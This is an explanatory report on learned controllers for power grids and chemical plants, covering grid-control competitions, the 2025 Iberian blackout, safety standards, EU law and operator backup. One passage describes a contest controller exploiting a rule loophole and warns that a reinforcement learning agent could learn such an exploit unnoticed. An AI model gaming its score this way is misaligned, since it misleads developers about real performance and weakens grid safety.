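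The frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but the voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Operators can then connect a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power.

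Overloaded lines usually allow more time, because the metal takes a while to heat up. But operators cannot wait for an overload to occur. They follow the N-1 rule, under which the grid must be able to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. When a line fails, its power moves to the remaining lines:

new flow on line A = old flow on A + L × flow on the lost line

where L is the share that moves to line A. Suppose line A carries 60 MW and has a limit of 100, while line B carries 80 MW. If B fails and 60 percent of its flow moves to A, line A has to carry 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 108 MW. Nothing has failed yet and no line is above its limit, but the operators already have to act.

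The N-1 rule requires a power grid to keep working after any single component fails. It gives much less protection when one failure causes another, because it doesn't cover combinations of failures. A test grid with 186 lines has 186 single-line failures to check, but 17,205 possible pairs.

| Event | Typical time to respond | What can make the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a large generator | Seconds | Local automatic controllers |
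| Fast rise in voltage | Seconds to about a minute | Automatic voltage control |
| Overloaded line | Minutes | An operator, or software that an operator can overrule |
| Switching plan for the hours ahead | Tens of minutes | Operators with slower models |
| Plan for the next day | Hours | People, with any model they have time to check |

### Rerouting power

Learned controllers could work at several of these speeds. They could set the voltage targets of generators, connect shunt reactors, or decide when batteries charge and when flexible customers use power. Much of the published research concerns overloaded lines. Operators mainly relieve these by paying power stations to change their output, which is called redispatch, or by switching lines and connections to reroute power.

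Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of options is enormous. At many substations, each line, generator or customer can connect to either of two metal bars, and separating the bars changes where the power flows. A substation with seven connections has 55 useful arrangements, according to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators. A single substation in the benchmark's larger grids can have more than 65,000.

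In the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, a controller has to keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks, in five-minute steps, while demand, weather and outages change. The competitions use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces the contests from 2019 to 2023. The first used a grid of only 14 substations. One of its successful entries introduced a warning threshold, so that the controller acted only when a line was heavily loaded, and every later solution did the same. The 2022 winner was a program modelled on the game-playing system AlphaZero that searched through sequences of actions. Expert systems without reinforcement learning also finished in the top three several times.

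### The best results so far

Results from 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on the size of the grid.

| Study | Simulated grid | Best method | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | 14 substations, one month | Reinforcement learning plus a rule to wait when lines are safe | Survived 99% of the time on average | 74% without the rule |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 118 substations, one month, with unannounced outages | Reinforcement learning plus a rule to restore the original layout | Survived 28% | 4% without the rule |
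| Zetto and colleagues | 14 substations, four weeks | AlphaZero-style search | Survived 98.4% | 10.5% when doing nothing; 91.8% with a strong earlier method |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues | 118 substations, one week, with deliberate attacks on lines | Optimisation and simulation, nothing learned | Completed 189 of 208 weeks | Doing nothing completed 152 of 764 weeks in a separate set, where the full controller completed 706 |

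The two results of Marchesini and colleagues show how badly standard learning methods can scale. Reinforcement learning could do better, since each run had at most 48 hours of computing and the agents could choose from only 50 switching actions. Agents trained with added penalties for overloads and blackouts performed poorly even on the small grid, and they broke the overload limits more severely than agents trained without the penalties.

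The 98.4 percent survival figure measures how long the grid stayed up, so a run that collapses near the end of the month still scores highly. If collapses happened halfway through on average, about 3 percent of the four-week runs would have ended in a blackout, or one every two and a half years. The figure averages the peaks reached in four training runs, so it may slightly overstate the method's performance. Zetto and colleagues obtained it by rewarding survival alone. A more complicated reward with several goals did much worse, and agents that saw only the line loads learned faster and more steadily than agents that saw everything.

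The strongest result on the large grid came from a controller with no learned decision rule. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe this controller, their entry in the 2026 contest, in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. The controller uses formulas like the one for lines A and B to find promising actions, simulates each ten minutes ahead, and picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for overloads, wasted renewable energy and redispatch. It decided in less than 0.77 seconds in 99 percent of cases, and its slowest decision took about 10 seconds, which is fast enough for steps of five minutes.

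They also tried learned components. One that suggested extra actions brought no measurable gain, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written ranking, and one that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. Other learning methods might do better, but the test shows why researchers should compare a learned grid controller with good optimisation as well as with doing nothing.

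The 19 failures in 208 simulated weeks amount to almost five blackouts a year. This rate does not predict how often a real grid would fail, because the contest schedules an attack in each of three regions about every 32 hours. The controller also exploits a rule that cancels an attack if one of the lines it could target in that region is already out of service. It keeps one such line disconnected in each region when it can. In the 764 local runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. The controller completed 706 runs with this tactic and 679 without it, so most of its success does not depend on the tactic.

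A storm can still hit a region where one line is already down, and disconnecting lines leaves fewer routes for the power. Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed this tactic deliberately and explain it in detail. A reinforcement learning agent could discover the same loophole during training, and its developers might notice only that its score had improved.

Size is another limitation. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls 118 substations a real-size grid, but Marchesini and colleagues point out that operators such as RTE may have to model hundreds or thousands of connection points. They also note that the simulator disconnects overloaded lines more readily than operators would allow and its data are synthetic.

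### What utilities are using

Some grid operators have tested switching software on their own data, though much of this software uses optimisation rather than machine learning. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes a test with the German transmission operators on 71 past days. The software chose switching plans that reduced simulated redispatch by about 7 percent. The paper recommends that a person review each plan, since the model may omit some of the real grid's constraints. At TenneT, the Dutch operator, researchers used real operating data to calculate switching plans for the following day. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) presents the result as decision support, so the operator still chooses which plan to use.

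The review takes up much of the available time. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), German operators typically spend about 45 minutes on this kind of switching plan, while Belgian operators aim for less than 30. The paper concludes that software has to deliver its proposals within 15 minutes to leave enough time for checking. The paper's method does not calculate short circuits or stability in the seconds after a fault, so the review has to cover both.

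Most of the AI in use at utilities is less directly involved in controlling the grid. Utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026). PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, uses a tool called HyperQ to review applications from new power plants. Its chief strategy officer wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) that PJM was not talking about autonomous operation of the grid. California's operator, CAISO, chose a generative AI product called Genie for a pilot that analyses outage data, which engineers had done by hand. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power* adds that the software could eventually trigger decisions in real time, which would go well beyond the pilot.

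The US government is paying for more ambitious tools through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science and energy. Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14.2 million project to develop GridFM, a foundation model for grids, with partners that include Con Edison, National Grid and New York's grid operator. The project aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to plan for new consumers of electricity. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* reports that GENCO, a neural network from this effort, passed a validation on the layout of a real transmission grid, which is evidence about its calculations but not about its safety as a controller.

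Other Genesis projects are meant to help grid operators more directly. PNNL (2026), a government laboratory, describes a proposed national platform that would support operators in real time. Argonne National Laboratory has developed GridMind, a language-model adviser that recommends and explains actions but does not replace the operator. The DOE says the programme aims to make grid decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, a 45-minute switching decision would take between half a minute and a little over two minutes. That would leave plenty of time for a human check but would be too slow for the first seconds after a power station fails.

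None of these projects puts a learned model in closed-loop control of a transmission grid, though a utility could have such a controller without having published anything about it. Learned control of batteries or local networks is easier to introduce because each device is small, but the combined effect of many devices can be large.

### A hundred thousand batteries

A home battery that can deliver 5 kW has a negligible effect on a national grid. But if 100,000 of them respond to the same price signal by starting to discharge at full power, they add 500 MW at once. If they were all charging at 5 kW beforehand, the change is 1,000 MW. In the 30 GW system with an H of 2 seconds, a sudden 1,000 MW change moves the frequency by about 0.4 Hz a second until other equipment responds.

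The danger comes from the shared price signal. If each battery independently had an even chance of discharging, the total would typically be within 1 MW of 250 MW, because the individual differences would nearly cancel out. A common price prevents this cancellation. It can also start an oscillation in which a high price makes all the batteries discharge, the extra supply lowers the price, and they all start charging again.

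Learned controllers could act alike even without a common price. If a manufacturer installs the same trained policy in every battery, all the copies will respond the same way to the same weather forecast or dip in voltage. This is the interaction described earlier for two furnace burners, but with far more controllers. A software update could also change the behaviour of every battery overnight.

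Random delays are a simple way to keep batteries from all responding to a price signal at once. If each battery waits for a random time of up to 15 minutes, the 500 MW arrives at about 33 MW a minute, which other generators can follow much more easily. Emergency responses cannot wait that long, so engineers have to choose local rules whose combined effect steadies the grid. Without such rules, a grid can black out, as happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

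### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity. An expert panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, published the findings in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The panel included the Spanish and Portuguese operators, but experts from Austria and Hungary led it.

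In the half hour before the blackout, power flows on the European grid oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain. Earlier, when the voltage was low, they had disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, adds that Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling power stations for that day than for any other day recorded in 2025.

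Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed account of the final minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects |
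| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Only 22 seconds passed between the first of these trips and the loss of step. A voltage feedback loop caused the cascade. Most of Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at full output absorbs 10 at half output and none after it trips. Each loss of generation therefore raised the voltage, and the higher voltage tripped more plants.

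Sensible local actions can add up to a collapse. Suppose every plant that trips raises the voltage by 2 kV, and the plants are set to trip at 435 kV, 436 kV, 437 kV and so on. The voltage is 434 kV when one plant fails for some other reason. This raises the voltage to 436 kV, and two more plants trip to protect their equipment. The voltage rises to 440 kV and trips another four, then to 448 kV and trips another eight. If the lowest setting had been 440 kV, the first failure would have tripped nothing.

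Spain had very little of this margin. Its rules allowed up to 435 kV on the main grid but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips did not comply with the requirements, and some plants disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Rooftop solar systems also tripped on high voltage, and the grid operators could not see or control most of them.

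The grid's usual defences were designed for other faults. Calculations that morning had found the system N-1 secure, but the N-1 rule covers the loss of one component, not a chain of losses with a common cause. Automatic disconnection of customers worked as intended, but it responds to low frequency and could not lower the voltage. In the panel's simulations, more inertia did not keep Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. Extra capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain had spare capacity, since only about 58 percent of its shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but operators had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time.

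The causes the panel identified involve fixed settings, protective relays, the control of conventional and renewable plants, and manual switching, not AI. The panel recommends that generators adjust their reactive power to the voltage and that shunt reactors switch automatically. Ordinary controllers can do both, so preventing another such blackout would not require AI. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as already technologically deployable.

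But learned controllers could repeat the same mistake. If engineers train a solar farm's controller to maximise the farm's earnings while protecting its equipment, and the simulator holds the rest of the grid steady, training will not reward the controller for supporting its neighbours' voltage. The L2RPN simulations would not expose the problem, because they advance in five-minute steps and the whole collapse took less than a third of one step. Engineers would have to test many copies of the controller together in a simulator that follows voltage and frequency through the first seconds after a fault.

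## What do the rules require, and what would prove a controller safe?

Engineering standards require much more proof of safety for the trip than for the controller whose failures it guards against. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants.

Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without its trip, and the company will accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail on at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002. The standards sort such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 2.

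| Level | Probability of failing when needed, for systems that act at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems that act more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Under the UK Health and Safety Executive's limit, nobody may rely on an ordinary control system to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. That rate is the upper limit of the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 1, so an ordinary controller needs no SIL, whether it is a PID loop or a neural network.

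For hardware, engineers can calculate the figure from wear and testing:

average probability of failing when needed ≈ failures a year × years between tests ÷ 2

A shutoff valve that sticks 0.02 times a year, with a test every year, comes to 0.01. Testing every six months halves that.

Software doesn't wear out, but it makes the same mistake every time the same conditions recur. The standards call this a systematic failure and try to prevent it with a written specification, a trace from each requirement to the code, and tests of each requirement. A rule that closes the inlet at 4.8 metres is easy to test at 4.79 and 4.81. In a trained network, no particular weight contains that rule, and the training data largely replace the specification. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. According to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence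 — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), some standards forbid AI outright.

### Three places for AI

The technical report distinguishes three uses of AI:

- AI can be part of the safety function, like a network that decides when to trip a reactor.
- AI can control the equipment while a conventional safety function guards it, as at Yokkaichi.
- Engineers can use AI to help design a safety function.

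The report also suggests classifying AI by how close it is to the safety function. Levels A and B cover AI used inside a safety function or in its development. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. Level D covers AI that is so well separated that it has no effect on the safety function. India has adopted the report unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) includes the full table.

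A second scale sorts the technology into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. At Level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes.

A learned controller with a separate trip belongs at Level C rather than Level D if it runs a column so close to its limit that the trip may have to act more often, which is the table's own example of Level C. The difference matters most for adaptive controllers, because the table allows learning during operation only at Level D. According to ISO/IEC, a system that keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. By the table's logic, an adaptive controller that can cause trips fits none of the levels, although the classification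 is only an example and the report imposes no requirements.

A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn this description into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses, to be read alongside the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, assigns the work to a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. So a company that wants to put a neural network inside a trip today has no finished specification to follow.

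### What the security agencies recommend

The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary, but it specifically covers AI in operational technology. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in the plant, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Under the second, plant owners should check whether an established technology would already do the job. The balance displays missing at Texas City are clearly one such technology.

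The guidance lists ten risks: manipulation, poor data, drift, unexplained decisions, false alarms that overload operators, dependence on AI that erodes manual skills, difficulty meeting regulations, poor compatibility with old equipment, added complexity and unreliability. Under unreliability, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can invent plausible but false information.

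The boundary between safety decisions and other control decisions is not obvious. A trip is clearly a safety decision, and choosing a slightly cheaper operating temperature usually isn't. Alhazmi's language-model supervisors chose between reducing production, changing vessel levels and shutting the plant down while a reactor approached its pressure limit. Many engineers would call those safety decisions, even though an independent trip could still have overridden them on a real plant.

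On responsibility, the agencies are brief: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to be careful with any AI that acts directly, since trouble can escalate before operators notice. Owners should also

- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control,
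- add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass it, to existing safety and emergency procedures,
- log the AI's inputs and outputs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines,
- test first on separate equipment, then with real hardware in the loop, before any trial in production, and
- get contracts that disclose the AI inside a product and let the operator disable it.

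The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access back in. This works for an AI that only gives advice, because a person types in its suggestions. It is hard to reconcile with a language-model supervisor that runs in the cloud and sends setpoints to the plant, which needs that access.

### Which controllers does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its main requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Companies may use these systems, but they have to assess the risks, show that the systems perform accurately and provide for human oversight.

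The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or whose failure may endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second part of this definition can include systems that seem unrelated to safety.

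For infrastructure, however, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret the rules narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, AI is covered only if it directly protects the physical infrastructure and is used by an organisation that its government has designated as a critical entity. AI pressure sensors for water networks are covered, as is AI that looks for anomalies in critical grid functions such as stability. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not covered, provided other systems handle safety.

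A provider could argue either way about whether the legal definition covers a learned controller that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks. The controller's purpose is to hold a target at the lowest cost, which sounds like optimisation, and the draft guidelines exclude optimisation. But a wrong dose could make people ill, which fits the second half of the definition. The question will stay open until the final guidelines or a court settles it.

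A high-risk AI system stays on the list even if a person approves each of its actions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. They also treat linked AI agents with a common high-risk purpose as one system, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting an AI supervisor into parts that each look harmless.

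The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include chemical production or food processing, so the Act reaches such plants mainly through their equipment. The European Commission explains that AI is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under certain EU product laws and needs assessment by an outside body. Those laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A neural network inside a pressure-limiting device could therefore count as high-risk, but one that adjusts a column's setpoints to save steam probably would not.

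| Use of AI | How EU law reaches it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in electricity, gas, heating or water supply | High-risk list, if the user is a designated critical entity | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres | Product law, if an outside body must assess the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | New requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
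| Ordinary optimisation of a chemical plant or dairy | Usually not high-risk | None |

Systems already in use before these dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities, which run many waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the amending regulation, the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells one controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years. The exemption gives companies a reason not to update an old model even when it no longer matches the plant, particularly since it is debatable whether retraining on new data changes a system's design.

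### Is a retrained model a change to the plant?

Major-hazard law is clearer. In the United States, the process safety rule of OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, applies to plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires a written procedure for any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, except for a "replacement in kind" that meets the same design specification. Before making a change, the company must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The company must also inform and train the affected staff before starting up the changed process.

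The case for treating a retrained network as a replacement in kind is weak, even if its inputs, outputs and limits stay the same. An appendix to the rule, which is guidance, not a requirement, lists computer program revisions as an example of equipment changes. New weights can also change how the controller moves the valves in every condition the plant meets, which a new pump of the same model would not do. The EU's Seveso III Directive on major accidents likewise requires operators to have procedures for planning modifications, and to review their safety documents when a modification could significantly affect major-accident hazards.

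An adaptive controller is harder to fit into these rules because it may change its parameters every minute, and no committee can review each change. The practical solution is to review the allowed range in advance. If engineers restrict a gain to between 0.5 and 2 and show that the loop is stable across that range, even while the gain is changing, then an adjustment from 1.1 to 1.2 is part of a design they have already approved. Widening the range to 3 would require a new review. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified and assessed beforehand.

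Grid regulators mostly control change through cybersecurity and staffing rules. In North America, the mandatory standards of NERC, the reliability organisation, require operators of important control systems to record the software they run and authorise changes to it. Operators of the most critical systems generally also have to test changes before putting them into service. A retrained model would arguably count as new software under these rules. NERC also requires certified people in the control-room positions that keep the grid reliable, so a utility could not simply give those positions to an AI. Neither set of rules specifies how well a learned controller must perform.

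### What four good years prove

A company might prefer to point to experience. ENEOS Materials' controller has been in routine use for more than four years without a reported problem. If failures are random and independent, with a constant average of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. Four years without a failure therefore show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.75 a year (3 divided by 4), or one failure every 16 months.

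| Dangerous failures per hour to rule out | Failure-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (HSE's limit for ordinary control) | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 342 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 |

A single failure during that time would raise the 34 years to 54. By the same arithmetic, a trip would have to work on 299 demands in a row to establish a failure rate below one in a hundred.

Even these figures are optimistic for a learned controller, because its mistakes are largely systematic. If a policy always mishandles a certain combination of cold weather and unusual feed, and that combination occurs on average once in ten years, there is a 67 percent chance that four years will pass without it. A clean operating record over those years would show only that the combination did not occur. Retraining also makes the record weaker evidence, since the new version has not run in the conditions the old one handled. And a hundred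 plants running the same policy for a year do not provide a hundred independent years of evidence if they would all make the same mistake.

Frequent events are much easier to learn from. Suppose a column tripped four times a year under its old controls and not at all in the first year with a learned controller. If the true rate were still four, a year without trips would have a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8 percent. That is decent evidence that the safety system now has to act less often, unless the plant also replaced a faulty sensor or ran at lower throughput that year. So a plant can measure within a year or two whether a controller makes dangerous situations more common, though measuring how often they end in an accident would take millennia.

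### Simulation and proof

Simulation can supply the missing years quickly. If 3,000 simulated start-ups all succeed, the failure rate in simulation is probably below 0.1 percent. After a million successes, it is probably below 0.0003 percent. But suppose one real start-up in a hundred involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a sticking valve. In the worst case, the controller fails every time that happens, so the upper limit on the real failure rate is about 1.1 percent after 3,000 runs and still about 1 percent after a million. Another week spent measuring valves would then help more than another million runs.

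Formal verification replaces samples with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. Suppose a tiny network computes a valve opening from the error e:

opening = 20 + 5 × max(0, e) − 4 × max(0, e − 2)

The error can be anything from −3 to 5, and the opening must stay below 40 percent. A simple method bounds each term separately. The second term is at most 25 and the third subtracts at least 0, so the opening is at most 45. This limit is too high to prove the requirement. It exceeds the true maximum of 33 because the method combines the largest second term with the smallest subtraction, and these never occur together. Splitting the range at 2 and 3.5 and repeating the calculation on each part gives upper limits of 30, 37.5 and 39. All three are below 40, so the requirement holds for every possible error, including values nobody tested.

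A network with thousands of such terms may need an enormous number of pieces. The proof also covers only the valve opening. To prove that a tank never overflows, engineers have to add models of the tank, the pump and the sensor, and the result is only as accurate as those models. A proof holds only for one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat the verification after retraining.

### Putting the evidence together

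A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes such an argument for AI, in which engineers justify their methods and acceptance limits based on how much risk people will tolerate.

Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find, but only if somebody looks for them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that work on the safety case had suffered because many people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A company that has bought a controller and is counting on the savings could easily make the same assumption, which is a good reason to have an outsider review the case.

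A sound case for a learned controller may depend surprisingly little on the network. Suppose a plant has to show that a vessel will burst no more than once in 10,000 years. It could make four claims:

1. The controller causes at most one dangerous rise in pressure a year. Three years without one, using the same version, support this at 95 percent confidence, if the conditions were typical.
2. The trip fails on at most one demand in a hundred, according to its test records.
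3. The relief valve also fails at most once in a hundred, according to inspections.
4. The controller, trip and relief valve share no sensor, power supply or other part that could disable them together.

As in a layers-of-protection analysis, the plant multiplies the rates: 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts a year. Nobody has to prove that the network will make the right decision in every situation, but the plant has to keep counting how often the pressure starts rising dangerously. If that happens three times a year, the expected interval between bursts falls from 10,000 years to about 3,300, and the plant has to improve its protection or switch the controller off.

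## Can human operators serve as the backup?

When a plant switches off a misbehaving controller, something else has to run the process. Conventional automation had already failed on the two valves at Yokkaichi, so an operator would have to adjust them by hand. CISA's guidance lists manual control as a fallback for AI, but it also lists the erosion of manual skills as a risk of using AI.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how these two points are connected. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about process plants with conventional automation, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more it may depend on its operator.

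### The jobs that remain

Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly routine. Operators keep the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, and they must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. They therefore face the rare and difficult cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

Operators lose manual skill when they don't use it. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new target value with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners make it swing around the target. After years of watching an automated unit, an experienced operator may control it like a beginner. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own last correction.

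Operators' knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over from a failed controller has to act without that preparation.

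Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, as one did at Texas City. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking the controller's decisions is harder still. If a plant installs a controller because it can weigh more measurements faster than a person can, an operator cannot verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

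Automation can still make the plant safer overall. Suppose operators face 20 upsets a year and mishandle two of them. A new controller then handles 15 of the 20 by itself. The remaining five are harder, and the operators have had less practice. If they mishandle two of the five, the plant is no safer than before. If they mishandle fewer, it is safer. Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect some loss of skill but does not measure it, so the argument alone cannot show which plants would become safer.

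### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion struck the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that for several hours after a lightning strike, operators received an estimated rate of more than one alarm every two to three seconds. Meanwhile, liquid was building up in a knock-out vessel, a drum that catches liquid carried along with gas. Several operators failed to identify the problem, and the vessel overfilled.

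In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm, and at one minute per alarm the two of them could have dealt with only 22.

The alarm system gave them little help in choosing which 22. It displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informative. The official investigation recommended making safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest.

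HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. Staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. These failings are a reason not to treat the accident as simple operator error, since the operators serving as backup had been given a job that nobody could have done.

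HSE's current advice, in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, is that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry out that response before the situation escalates. Learned controllers could make this harder. If a controller that moves 13 valves fails, it may disturb many flows at once, so the operator could have to take control of the plant while receiving a flood of alarms.

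### How often do people save the day?

Wen and colleagues studied 30 US chemical accidents and found that human intervention fully worked in two, partly worked in three and failed in 25. They classified six as over-reliance on automation, where people delayed acting because they trusted it, and five as passive monitoring, where people were tired or disengaged. They extracted the data with a language model and checked it by hand.

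The 25 failures show that people sometimes fail as a backup, and roughly how, but the five-in-six figure does not measure how often operators fail overall. If operators stop 900 upsets out of 1,000, and investigators study only the other 100, the reports will contain almost no successful interventions.

Risk analysts use standard values for the probability of human failure. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, lists a typical value of 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, but 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm. Wen describes the operator of an automated plant as a standby component. A shutoff valve is also on standby, and its average reliability falls if engineers test it less often. An operator who hasn't run a unit by hand for three years has plausibly become less reliable too, but the standard 0.1 makes no allowance for this.

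### When computer help works

There is a good case for giving operators more help. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* cites studies that name human error as the root cause of 60 to 80 percent of industrial accidents. These percentages depend on how far back investigators trace the causes. An investigator could attribute the Milford Haven accident to operators who did not notice a vessel filling or to engineers who gave them 2,040 poorly ranked alarms. Either way, better information would have helped the operators.

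AI could reduce the load on operators. At Yokkaichi, it took over an adjustment that operators had made dozens of times a shift. Software that groups alarms by cause could replace dozens of messages with one giving the cause, such as liquid accumulating in a vessel. Honeywell's product is meant to warn operators before an alarm sounds.

Early experiments that Bainbridge reviews found that help from computers works only under some conditions. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Ephrath (1980) found that computer advice made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Johannsen and Rouse (1981) found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply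 when the aircraft had an emergency.

This suggests that help is most useful when people are busy, but that may also be when they are least willing to accept it. Sinaiko (1972) observed that people left most decisions to a computer when the load was light but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. Bainbridge reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and several of the experiments concerned flying. These findings are a reason to test AI advice with busy operators, but they don't show how much it would help in a refinery.

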